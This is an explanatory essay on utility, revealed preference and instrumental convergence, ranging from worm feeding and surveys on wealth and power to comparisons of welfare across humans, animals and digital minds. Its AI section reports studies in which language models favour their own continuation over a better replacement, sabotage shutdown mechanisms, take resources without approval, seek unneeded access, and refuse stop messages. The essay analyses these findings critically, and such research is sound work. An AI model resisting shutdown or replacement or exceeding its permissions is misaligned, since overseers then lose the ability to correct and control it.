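The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons. Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) applied the test of revealed preference to its feeding in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility*. The worms could feed on two kinds of bacteria, and the researchers varied the density of each. A lower density works like a higher price, because the worm gets less food per minute. The worms' choices passed the test, and a type of utility function that economists use for human consumers fitted them well.

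An agent needs very little psychology to pass. Imagine a feeding machine with a timer that makes it spend alternate minutes at each of two foods, however much each yields. It divides its time equally, just as the person in the earlier example divided her money equally between two goods, so its choices maximise the same function, ln x + ln y. It would pass in any number of rounds without comparing the foods.

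Worms do more than this, since they learn which foods to prefer. The test also counts equal amounts of food as the same outcome, so an animal can fail it, which was not possible with the construction that gave a utility function to a robot spinning against a wall. But a worm can pass without having anything like a judgement about what is best. A later paper from the same laboratory, Millet, Faumont and colleagues (2025), *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior*, reports that worms choose roughly as if effort lowered the value of a food. A simple mechanism might produce that pattern too.

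A worm's ranking may still agree with what is biologically good for it. *Caenorhabditis elegans Genomic Response to Soil Bacteria Predicts Environment-Specific Genetic Effects* reports tests that offered worms four bacterial foods, two at a time. The worms preferred the foods on which they had higher fitness, with *Pseudomonas* ranked first and *M. luteus* last on both measures. Natural selection probably explains this match, which the axioms of utility theory do not require.

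### What language models say they prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utility functions in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. The model had to reply with A or B. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, then fitted a utility function that allows for varying answers. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and

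P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model picks the better outcome about 76% of the time.

The fit improved with model size. A model answering at random would form a circle like the one in the dean's office in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

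Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have values in a meaningful sense and do not merely parrot opinions. They could estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and their estimates were more accurate for larger models. This is evidence that the model computes a ranking, but it does not show what the ranking represents. A program that always chose the option that came first in the alphabet would be consistent, because its choices would never form a circle. A model that had learned which outcomes people usually describe as good could also be very consistent, and its internal activity would reflect that knowledge.

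The forced-choice format may create some of the preferences, because a model with a gap in its preferences, like the woman with the egg and the album, must still answer A or B. Averaging over the two orders removes one distortion but hides another, because a model that always answers A will look indifferent between the outcomes even though its answers don't depend on them.

Different questions can also give conflicting results. By varying the number of people in each outcome, the researchers estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the same model may deny this preference when asked directly. A person who did this might be hiding her real view, but the model may also have no settled view, and its answer may depend on the question.

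Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, measured how much a model's assigned role affects its answers. They gave 23 models 1,000 imaginary decisions about replacing one AI system with another that had slightly better test scores on average. Each model answered once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. If its answers depended only on the scores, the two should agree.

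Of the 23 models, 13 kept the old system when they played it but replaced it when they played the new one in more than 40% of the scenarios. The rate was 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast. It also depended on wording, and changed for one version of Qwen3-30B when the researchers added a sentence to its instructions.

| What the added sentence told the model | Rate of role-dependent answers |
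|---|---|
| Nothing added | 76.6% |
| A competitor would answer too, for comparison | 81.4% |
| The new system was a further-trained version of the old one | 67.9% |
| To put the company's utility above its own interests | 48.3% |
| To accept replacement | 32.1% |

Migliarini and colleagues interpret the role-dependent answers as a bias towards self-preservation. However, the model was not really either system, and it favoured whichever one the researchers told it that it was, as an actor might argue for his character. When models judged the same cases as outsiders, their answers tended to match those they had given as the replacement. For models with the highest rates, the outsider answers matched those given as the system in use much less, so the threatened role distorted these models' answers more. This fits self-preservation, but a model that had learned from stories how a threatened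 machine talks might answer the same way.

Even a very low rate does not prove good judgement. When the researchers used real test results and the models' own names, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including some with lower scores.

### How much money people want

Most people do not seem to want unlimited money, even if it would help with almost any goal. In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked 7,860 people in 33 countries to imagine their absolutely ideal life and choose how much money they would have in it, ignoring how they would get it. The options ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, according to *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, published by the research centre CUSP. Fewer than 25% chose the largest sum, and most people thought they could have their ideal life with $10 million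 or less. A majority held this view in 86% of the countries, according to Cosmos' *Who wants to be a billionaire*.

Countries differed in how many people had unlimited wants, and culture did not explain all of the differences. Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* singles out China as an anomaly because few people there had unlimited wants, although its culture is collectivist and accepts inequality.

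Ten million dollars is far more than most people will ever have, so nearly everyone who named that sum as their limit could use more money now. A woman with $20,000 who wants $10 million may take the same jobs and raises as someone who wants $100 billion. Their choices would differ only if she came close to her limit. The survey therefore fits the claim that resources are useful to most people, but it counts against the stronger claim that most people want to keep acquiring them indefinitely.

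The wording may have lowered the answers. CUSP describes the question as how much money people would *need* for their ideal life, and someone who needs $10 million might still be glad of $20 million. People gave up nothing by choosing more money in this imaginary choice, so anyone who simply preferred more to less should have taken the largest sum. Those who didn't may have thought that great wealth was unfair or would bring envy or worry, and some may have wanted to give a modest answer. People might respond differently to a real offer of $100 billion.

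Many economists hold that wants are insatiable in another way, because new wants replace those that people have satisfied. After the survey appeared, some of them cited work by Richard Easterlin and colleagues, based on American data from 1975 to 1991. Bain and Bongiorno, in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, object that this work relied on highly selective parts of the data, and they reanalysed the full set of 11,865 people. Their own 33-country survey cannot settle whether new wants replace old ones, because it did not follow anyone whose income was rising, and someone who names $10 million today might name $50 million once they have it.

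Some people may want money or status for its own sake. A miser who never spends his hoard does not support the claim that people pursue money as a means. Someone who wants to be the richest person in her street may never have enough, since her neighbours can get richer too. We can test whether a person wants something as a means by giving her what it is supposed to lead to and seeing whether she still pursues it. If she stops saving once she has a secure pension, she probably wanted the savings for security.

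### Power over others and freedom from others

Lammers and colleagues took a similar approach to power in 2016. They distinguished influence over other people from autonomy, or freedom from other people's influence. Their nine studies included experiments and surveys, and covered Europe, the United States and India. Experiencing power as autonomy predicted wanting more of it, but experiencing it as influence did not. Gaining autonomy, but not influence, reduced people's desire for power.

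An employee might seek promotion, for example, because her manager decides when she works. If the company lets her set her own hours, she may lose interest in becoming a manager. In that case, power over others was a means for her, as the instrumental convergence thesis suggests, but she stopped pursuing it once she could control her hours without it. Autonomy also gives her more choices later, so the result broadly agrees with the bias that Gallow and Tarsney find in randomly chosen goals.

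Autonomy may be partly a final goal, though. In several economic experiments, people preferred to keep the right to make a decision even when this did not raise their earnings. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) attributed this preference to the value people place on autonomy. Sloof and von Siemens (2017) attributed it to an illusion of control. If so, people wanted to keep the right to decide because they overestimated what it would get them, and autonomy was a means rather than a final goal.

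### Tests of AI systems

In 2025, He and colleagues created a benchmark called InstrumentalEval to test whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It has 76 tasks in which a model might, for example, avoid shutdown, copy itself or hide unwanted behaviour. Another language model judges whether each response shows an instrumental goal that nobody asked for.

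In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave these tasks to 16 successive versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. The last phase of the model's training rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, for instance in mathematics and coding.

| Stage of training | Responses that showed instrumental goals |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
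| After learning from comparisons between answers | 38.2% |
| Early in reinforcement learning (step 200) | 46.1% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

In a larger model of the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% after the first stage to 22.4% at the end. It should have kept rising if reinforcement learning steadily strengthened these goals.

The exact rates are uncertain. When Alparslan and colleagues used a second model as a judge, the two judges agreed on 69% of responses on average and on only 55% at the peak. The researchers also capped response length. If later versions of the model reason longer, the cap may have cut off some responses before they reached a plan, which would lower the final rate.

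Some of the prompts invite the behaviour. One asks the model to include steps that people might not notice right away, and another says that a boss who cares only about results may replace the model. A model might mention concealment just because it is following a hint or playing a part. Also, the benchmark measures what models write about a situation, and they may act differently with real tools.

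In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to avoid these problems by giving ten models ordinary office tasks on a simulated computer system. In one task, the model has to keep a cloud service running when its team is short of credits. It can cut costs and ask for more credits, or take them from another team without the required approval. Other shortcuts involved interfering with controls that would shut a machine down. The researchers checked what the model had done to the system instead of relying on its explanation.

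Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The researchers ran each task under eight conditions, with 210 runs per condition. The percentages below are calculated from the baseline and the differences they report.

| Condition | Runs in which the model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official method works | 1.9% |
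| The same, but success is described as critical | 1.9% |
| Rule against the shortcut is vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official method blocked | 17.6% |

The difference between 8.1% and 0.5% is the best evidence here that models take such steps because the steps are useful. Permission was the same in both conditions, so a general habit of doing whatever is allowed cannot explain the difference. But when the official method was blocked and models needed the shortcut to succeed, they still declined it in more than 80% of runs. When credits ran short, GLM-5.1 took some from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

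In most of the 86 cases, the model tried the official method first and used the shortcut when that failed. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. They also note that instrumental behaviour within a task does not show that agents with different final goals converge on the same means. A model that takes credits to keep a service running may not seek them otherwise.

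In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven models in charge of a computer system and gave them a total of 2,800 tasks. A judging model flagged 51 cases as power-seeking, which included gaining access or resources the model did not need. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of them. After correction, the rate of power-seeking ranged from 0% to 5.6% across the models. To check that the method could detect power-seeking, the researchers told one model to seek power, and the judge flagged every run.

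In some conditions, the researchers warned the model that they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. A model that wanted to survive might then seek more power. With the threat alone, the judge flagged 7 of 700 tasks, compared with 14 of 700 without it. These numbers are too small to show that the threat reduced power-seeking, but they show no increase.

Individual cases were often hard to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, but it tended to invent instructions for tasks later in its queue and start on them, which Azarm and colleagues regard as hallucination rather than strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 reacted to the threat by returning to tasks it had failed, and openly gave the 70% limit as its reason. This could reflect a wish to survive, but a diligent worker who was told that a score of 70% was required would do the same.

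Claude Opus 4.6 also refused 60–70% of the messages that told it to abandon a task because of a security problem. Its stated reason was that the messages might come from an impostor, since they arrived as user messages rather than system messages. The researchers could not send it a system message partway through a conversation. An engineer trying to stop the model would be right to worry about these refusals, even if they resulted from suspicion of fraud rather than a goal of continuing.

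Ambiguous instructions raise a similar problem for earlier tests of shutdown. In 2025 Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while solving simple mathematics problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then found that ambiguity explained much of this behaviour. If a model is told both to finish its problems and to allow a shutdown, it may be unclear which instruction takes priority. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) attributes such results to systems pursuing goals with tools and an awareness of their situation, not to a survival instinct. But an agent that misinterprets its instructions can pursue its goal in the same way, so this explanation leaves open whether clearer instructions would have prevented the sabotage.

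Models' stated preferences about power in the abstract are mixed. *Utility Engineering* found that larger models were more strongly opposed to outcomes that would give them power by force. Their preference for other kinds of power was moderate and did not change with size. Larger models were also more opposed than smaller ones to having their strongest preferences reversed, as Bostrom's argument about keeping final goals would predict. Mazeika and colleagues note that this does not mean the models actively resist such changes.

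### How much these results say about agents in general

This kind of evidence can refute general claims more easily than it can support them. If some people would stop at $10 million, then not every intelligent agent wants unlimited resources. But we cannot infer from the survey how common such limits are among other minds. Similarly, the worm's choices show that an agent can be consistent without much intelligence, and the Dutch adults' choices show that intelligent agents can be quite inconsistent.

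Humans, monkeys and worms all got many of their goals through natural selection, so what they have in common may be typical only of evolved agents. Language models did not evolve, but they are not an independent test, because they learned from human writing, in which people seek money, guard their independence and fear death, and fictional machines often refuse to be switched off. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities grew more alike as the models became larger, and suggested that overlapping training data was the cause. If so, agreement among many models is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent agents.

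Human writing also makes it hard to generalise from the low rates of forbidden shortcuts. Developers train these models to follow instructions, and an agent without that training might take the shortcut far more often. The tests were also short and used models that newer ones have since surpassed. Comparing how often a model takes a useful shortcut and a useless one is more informative than the overall rate, because the model and its training are the same in both cases.

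A more direct test of the instrumental convergence thesis would start with systems that had never learned from people, train them for very different final goals, and check whether they came to seek the same means. Systems that learn a game only by playing against themselves come fairly close, but the game's designer still decides whether resources help a player win.

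## Whether one agent's good can be compared with another's

An agent's choices are evidence of how it ranks outcomes. But when two agents want different things, anyone trying to do the best for both has to weigh one's gain against the other's loss. Suppose the person and the paperclip maker need the same supply of steel, which can be shared in two ways.

| | Person's utility | Paperclip maker's utility | Sum | Sum after doubling the paperclip maker's scale |
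|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Option B | 4 | 7 | 11 | 18 |

A has the higher sum at first. But the zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so we can double all the paperclip maker's numbers without changing its preferences, and then B has the higher sum. The same is true if we multiply its numbers by any k above 1.2. Neither agent's preferences determine what k should be.

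The choice of zero does not affect which sum is higher, because adding 100 to all the paperclip maker's numbers raises both sums by 100. It does affect which agent appears better off. Under A the person has 10 and the paperclip maker has 2, but after the addition the paperclip maker has 102.

Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, distinguish level comparisons, which are judgements about who is better off, from unit comparisons, which are judgements about who gains more. Someone who gives $5 towards a mosquito net makes a unit comparison if he believes that he loses much less than a child gains. They think it obvious that some comparisons of each kind are true, and that any sensible approach to large-scale public policy needs at least one kind.

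### Robbins's doubts

In the early twentieth century, most English economists accepted an argument for moving money from the rich to the poor. The more a person has of something, the less she values another unit of it. So an extra pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, and giving the rich person's pound to the poor person raises total utility, as long as this does not reduce production.

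Robbins (1932) objected that diminishing marginal utility describes how one person's gain from extra money changes as she gets richer, which doesn't show that a rich person gains less from it than a poor person would. A woman with logarithmic utility gains less from another pound when she has £200 than when she has £50, but it doesn't follow that when she has £200 she gains less from it than a neighbour with £50 would.

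Robbins supported this by asking how we could settle a disagreement. If two people disagree about whether a man prefers one thing to another, they can ask him or watch what he chooses. If they disagree about whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than someone else gets from £2,000, neither method works, because each man knows only his own satisfaction. A blood test would not measure satisfaction either. Robbins imagined a visitor from another civilisation who claimed that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. Robbins thought we could not prove this claim false, even if we called it hateful.

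Robbins accepted that people compare one person's satisfaction with another's every day. He thought we could defend treating people as equally capable of satisfaction on grounds of convenience or duty, but not on scientific grounds.

### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi thought that we cannot make moral decisions responsibly without comparing people's utilities, and that we are often quite able to do so. His method is to imagine being in each person's circumstances with that person's attitudes, and to ask which person's position we would prefer. We have to imagine their attitudes as well as their circumstances, because a man who hates opera will not learn what a ticket is worth to an opera lover by imagining himself at the performance with his own tastes.

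Harsanyi likened judging one person's utility against another's to the work of a historian with strong political views, who can come reasonably close to objectivity if he tries hard enough. He expected people who compared the same two individuals to usually reach fairly similar conclusions.

The method relies on what Harsanyi elsewhere called the similarity postulate. Once we have allowed for differences in taste, education and the like, we may assume that another person's basic reactions to a situation would be much like our own. He saw no reason to suppose that two people who behave alike in every observable way differ in some hidden way. On this view, the visitor needs evidence for his claim about castes, and we don't have to disprove it.

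Robbins could answer that a rule about what to assume is still a convention. But people use much the same rule when they conclude that a stranger with a broken leg is in pain, and few would abandon that conclusion only because they cannot prove it.

The rule is reasonable for humans partly because they share a body plan, a type of brain and a long evolutionary history. Other mammals share some of this and fish share less. The paperclip maker may share none of it. To imagine being the paperclip maker, the person would have to imagine caring only about paperclips. If the machine feels nothing, she has no experience to imagine.

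### Extended preferences

Harsanyi's method uses extended preferences, which rank combinations of a life and the tastes of whoever lives it. Extended preferences appeal to anyone who thinks well-being is the satisfaction of preferences. Ordinary preferences give a separate ranking for each person, but one person's extended preferences put everybody's possible lives in a single ranking. If that ranking obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, we can represent it with one utility function, which has the same unit for every life.

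Greaves and Lederman hold that it makes sense to prefer being someone else, even if nobody could have been someone else. On their view, John can prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus though he could never choose either, just as a sick man can prefer to be well when nothing will cure him.

The difficulty is that people may have different extended preferences. Harsanyi argued that they would agree if the lives were described fully enough. Suppose one person prefers an adventurous life with a taste for adventure, and another prefers a quiet life with a taste for quiet. Something in their genes or upbringing caused the difference. If the descriptions of the two lives included those causes, Harsanyi thought, both people would rank them the same way.

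Broome (1998) rejected this argument in *Extended preferences*, saying that it confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. In his example, which Greaves and Lederman borrow, Olga values intellectual achievement above high earnings, and Neil does the reverse. Even if we tell Olga that a banker's life comes with a love of money and the upbringing that produced it, she is still judging that life by her own values, and she may still prefer to be an academic who loves academic work.

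If people's extended preferences differ, someone has to combine them into one ranking. In a companion paper, Greaves and Lederman show that this raises a problem related to Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which proves that no method of combining individual rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. They recommend dropping one of the conditions, so that the comparison between two lives may also depend on how people rank other lives.

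Greaves and Lederman think the approach fails even with a good method of combining rankings. Olga may care so little for money that she would rather be an academic even if she had Neil's tastes. If her opinion counts towards what is good for Neil, he could be better off in a career he does not want. That contradicts the theory that extended preferences were meant to defend.

A defender could reply that fully informed and rational people never rank a worse life above a better one, so Olga would have to accept Neil's ranking of his own possible lives. But then, if two such people disagree about whether Olga's life or Neil's is preferable, neither life can be better than the other, and they cannot be equally good either. In a large population, someone will nearly always disagree. A single rational person who thought education made life worse could prevent us from saying that an educated woman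 is better off than an uneducated man whose life is otherwise similar.

If the defender calls all such disagreements irrational, the account becomes circular, because a preference is then rational only if it matches the facts about which life is better, and those facts depend on what rational people prefer. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and that people are rational only if they believe the truths of mathematics.

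Broome concludes that information about well-being cannot come only from preferences. Greaves and Lederman leave open whether preference theorists can find some other basis for comparison.

Including other kinds of agents would make agreement even less likely. The paperclip maker would presumably rank every life by how many paperclips exist in the world where that life is lived, so its extended preferences would give us no information about how well a human life goes.

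### Giving every agent the same range

Another proposal uses only each agent's own preferences, assigning 0 to the agent's worst possible outcome and 1 to its best. Suppose the person's utility ranges from 0 to 20 and the paperclip maker's from 0 to 10. After the adjustment, A gives them 0.5 and 0.2, and B gives them 0.2 and 0.7. B has the higher total, 0.9 to 0.7. Doubling the paperclip maker's scale no longer affects the comparison, because its highest possible utility doubles as well.

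The result depends on which outcomes are possible. Suppose someone discovers an ore deposit that raises the paperclip maker's highest possible utility to 100. Options A and B are the same as before, but A now has a total of 0.52 and B has 0.27, so A ranks higher. If the paperclip maker's utility could rise without limit, it would have no best outcome, and the method would not work for it.

The milk-fetcher is also a problem, because a quart of milk takes it from its worst outcome to its best. Delivering the milk therefore counts for as much as moving the person from the worst life she could have to the best.

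We might still accept equal ranges as a principle of fairness, and they could be a good rule for settling disputes between agents. But like giving each citizen one vote, this wouldn't measure how much each one has at stake.

### Comparing animals

Browning (2023), in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, illustrates a gap in the science of animal welfare with the example of a zoo manager who has money for either new logs for ten lungfish or a heated rock for a lion. She assumes that an animal's welfare consists in how good or bad its experiences feel. Scientists can estimate how an animal is doing relative to its own best and worst states but, unlike with inches and centimetres, they have no formula for converting one animal's scale into another's.

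She doubts that imagination can help, because a person who tries to judge whether a lungfish in a tank is better off than a lion on the grass will mostly report their own preferences and biases.

Comparing one agent's good with another's is a problem even within a species. Browning imagines scoring two otters, Paddy and Sneezy, on how strongly they react to crayfish. Paddy scores 200 and Sneezy 100. Paddy may enjoy the crayfish more, or she may show her feelings more.

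To decide between these explanations, we have to assume that the otters are alike in some respect. Across all conditions, Paddy's scores run from 15 to 350 and Sneezy's from 2 to 180. Each otter's score for the crayfish is about 55% of the way up its own range, so if both can feel equally strongly, they enjoy the crayfish about equally. If equal scores mean equal feelings, Paddy enjoys the crayfish twice as much.

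Browning thinks we can sometimes use biology to judge which assumption is more reasonable. The brain structures that produce feelings seem to have a common origin, at least across mammals, which is some evidence that mammals can feel with similar intensity. Outward responses are less reliable evidence. Tethering lowers the stress-hormone response of bulls and raises that of pigs, and prey animals often stay quiet when in pain, since a cry could attract predators.

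Many philosophers doubt that all species can feel equally strongly. Fischer and Sebo (2023), in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, suggest measuring every species' welfare on one scale from −1 to 1, with some species limited to part of it. In their invented figures, an elephant's welfare can range from −0.9 to 0.9 and an ant's from −0.009 to 0.009. An elephant at 10% of its worst possible welfare is at −0.09, and an ant at 50% of its worst is at −0.0045. The elephant is worse off, and its negative welfare equals that of twenty such ants combined. If both had the full range, the ant would be worse off. Višak (2022) defends equal ranges, arguing that species have the same capacity for welfare even if they differ in cognitive ability.

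The research organisation Rethink Priorities has tried to estimate real ranges, in a project that Bob Fischer led and describes in *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024). The researchers assumed that welfare consists in pleasure and pain. They reviewed the evidence on about 90 traits that might indicate how intensely an animal can feel, such as whether it plays or shows signs of anxiety. They combined the evidence using several models and adjusted the results for the chance that the animal feels nothing. These are some of the estimates the organisation published in 2023, with the human range set at 1.

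| Animal | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.52 | 0.005 to 1.03 |
| Chicken | 0.33 | 0.002 to 0.87 |
| Octopus | 0.21 | 0.004 to 1.47 |
| Honeybee | 0.07 | 0 to 0.46 |

By the median figures, three chickens together have about as much to gain or lose in an hour as one human. But the top of the interval for chickens is more than 400 times the bottom, so the estimate is of little help in a close decision.

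It is also hard to know whether the traits are the right ones to measure. Two species could both play yet feel very different amounts of pleasure, and nobody can measure the pleasure directly to check. Fischer and Sebo acknowledge that complex measures like these lead to disagreements that are hard to resolve, but they consider simple ones, such as counting neurons, clearly unreliable for many purposes. They think rough estimates can still help when the difference is large, as when a policy would spare a few people a small inconvenience but cause great suffering to many animals.

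Korsgaard thinks comparing how good lives are across species may be mistaken in principle. In her view, we can judge a life only by the standards of its own kind, so one elephant can have a better life than another elephant, but not a better life than an ant. Her view fits the idea that an animal's good depends on its nature. It is harder to accept if an animal's good depends on how it feels, since a severe pain in one species could be worse than a mild one in another.

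### Digital minds

If AI systems have feelings, these may differ from ours in origin, structure and function. Fischer and Sebo point out that a trait that indicates the intensity of an animal's pain might then indicate nothing about a machine's. But an AI system, unlike an ant, might be able to describe its experiences. Fischer and Sebo think it is reasonable to distrust such descriptions now, though we may have reason to give them some weight in the future.

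In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Bostrom argue that some digital minds, which they call super-beneficiaries, could gain far more from resources than humans do. Such minds might run faster than human brains, need less to live on, multiply quickly or feel more intense pleasure. Suppose one costs as much to support as a person, runs a thousand times as fast, and enjoys each hour of its own time as much as a person would. It gets a thousand hours of enjoyment for every hour by the clock. Someone who wanted only to maximise total well-being would give resources to the digital mind rather than to the person.

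Giving every agent the same range would not avoid this conclusion. If a program can be copied easily, its owner can create a million agents, each with a range from 0 to 1.

The claim that a machine benefits a thousand times as much as a person resembles the visitor's claim about his caste. The claim about the machine is easier to investigate in one way, because engineers can measure a program's speed and count its copies, but they would still need to know whether the program feels anything, and how strongly.

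Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise for anyone who is unsure how much weight digital minds should get. If super-beneficiaries received 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%, total well-being would be nearly as high as if super-beneficiaries received everything. Humans could still be much richer than they are now if digital minds made the economy vastly larger.

### What needs no comparison

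Some changes make everyone better off by their own preferences. When a woman buys a loaf for sixpence, she would rather have the loaf and the baker would rather have the sixpence. As Robbins pointed out, economists can explain the exchange without asking which of them gains more satisfaction. The same is true of agents with very different goals. If a person has scrap wire and a paperclip maker has a loaf of bread, both can gain by swapping.

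Agents often have more to exchange when they want different things. Two paperclip makers would have no reason to swap identical lengths of wire. But exchange guarantees only that each side gets something it prefers. If Ron, who was wrong about which drug would cure his pneumonia, trades the effective drug for the useless one, he gets the drug he prefers but stays ill.

Most policies help some agents and harm others, and the agents' preferences alone can't rank the results of such policies. Some economists have tried to extend the method by asking whether the winners could compensate the losers. Suppose a new road makes a rich man $110 better off and a poor woman $100 worse off. He could pay her $100 and still be $10 ahead, so neither of them would lose. But if he doesn't pay, calling the road an improvement means assuming that a dollar is worth the same to both of them, which Greaves and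 Lederman consider highly implausible.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose between options such as A and B in 1950. His solution starts from the disagreement point, which is what each agent gets if they fail to agree. It then selects the option with the highest product of gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the two agents' utilities under the agreement, and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities without one. Changing an agent's zero has no effect, because the same amount is added to u and d. Changing its unit multiplies every product by the same number, so the order stays the same.

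| | Product if disagreement gives both 0 | The same, after doubling the paperclip maker's scale | Product if disagreement gives the person 3 and the paperclip maker 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 × 2 = 20 | 10 × 4 = 40 | 7 × 2 = 14 |
| Option B | 4 × 7 = 28 | 4 × 14 = 56 | 1 × 7 = 7 |

With a disagreement point of zero, B has the higher product on either scale. Nash also allowed the agents to agree on a lottery. A 37% chance of A and a 63% chance of B gives them expected utilities of about 6.2 and 5.2. Their product is about 32, which is higher than the product from choosing B with certainty.

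Nash proved that his solution is the only one that meets four conditions. Changing the zero or unit of an agent's utility scale must not change the agreement. No alternative may be better for one agent and no worse for the other. Agents in identical positions must get the same. Removing options that the agents would not have chosen must not change the agreement.

None of these conditions refers to need. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing a loaf and neither gets any if they disagree. Ben's utility is the share he eats, and Ann's is the square root of hers. Ann's utility rises more slowly as her share grows, so she is less willing than Ben to risk a modest share for the chance of a larger one, perhaps because she is starving. Nash's solution therefore gives her a third of the loaf and Ben two thirds.

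The disagreement point can matter even more. In the last column of the table, the person has her own steel, which would give her a utility of 3 without an agreement, and the solution favours A. If the paperclip maker could destroy her steel before they negotiated, her disagreement utility would fall to 0 and the solution would favour B. A chicken cannot negotiate, so anyone who used Nash's method on its behalf would first have to decide what the chicken should get without an agreement.
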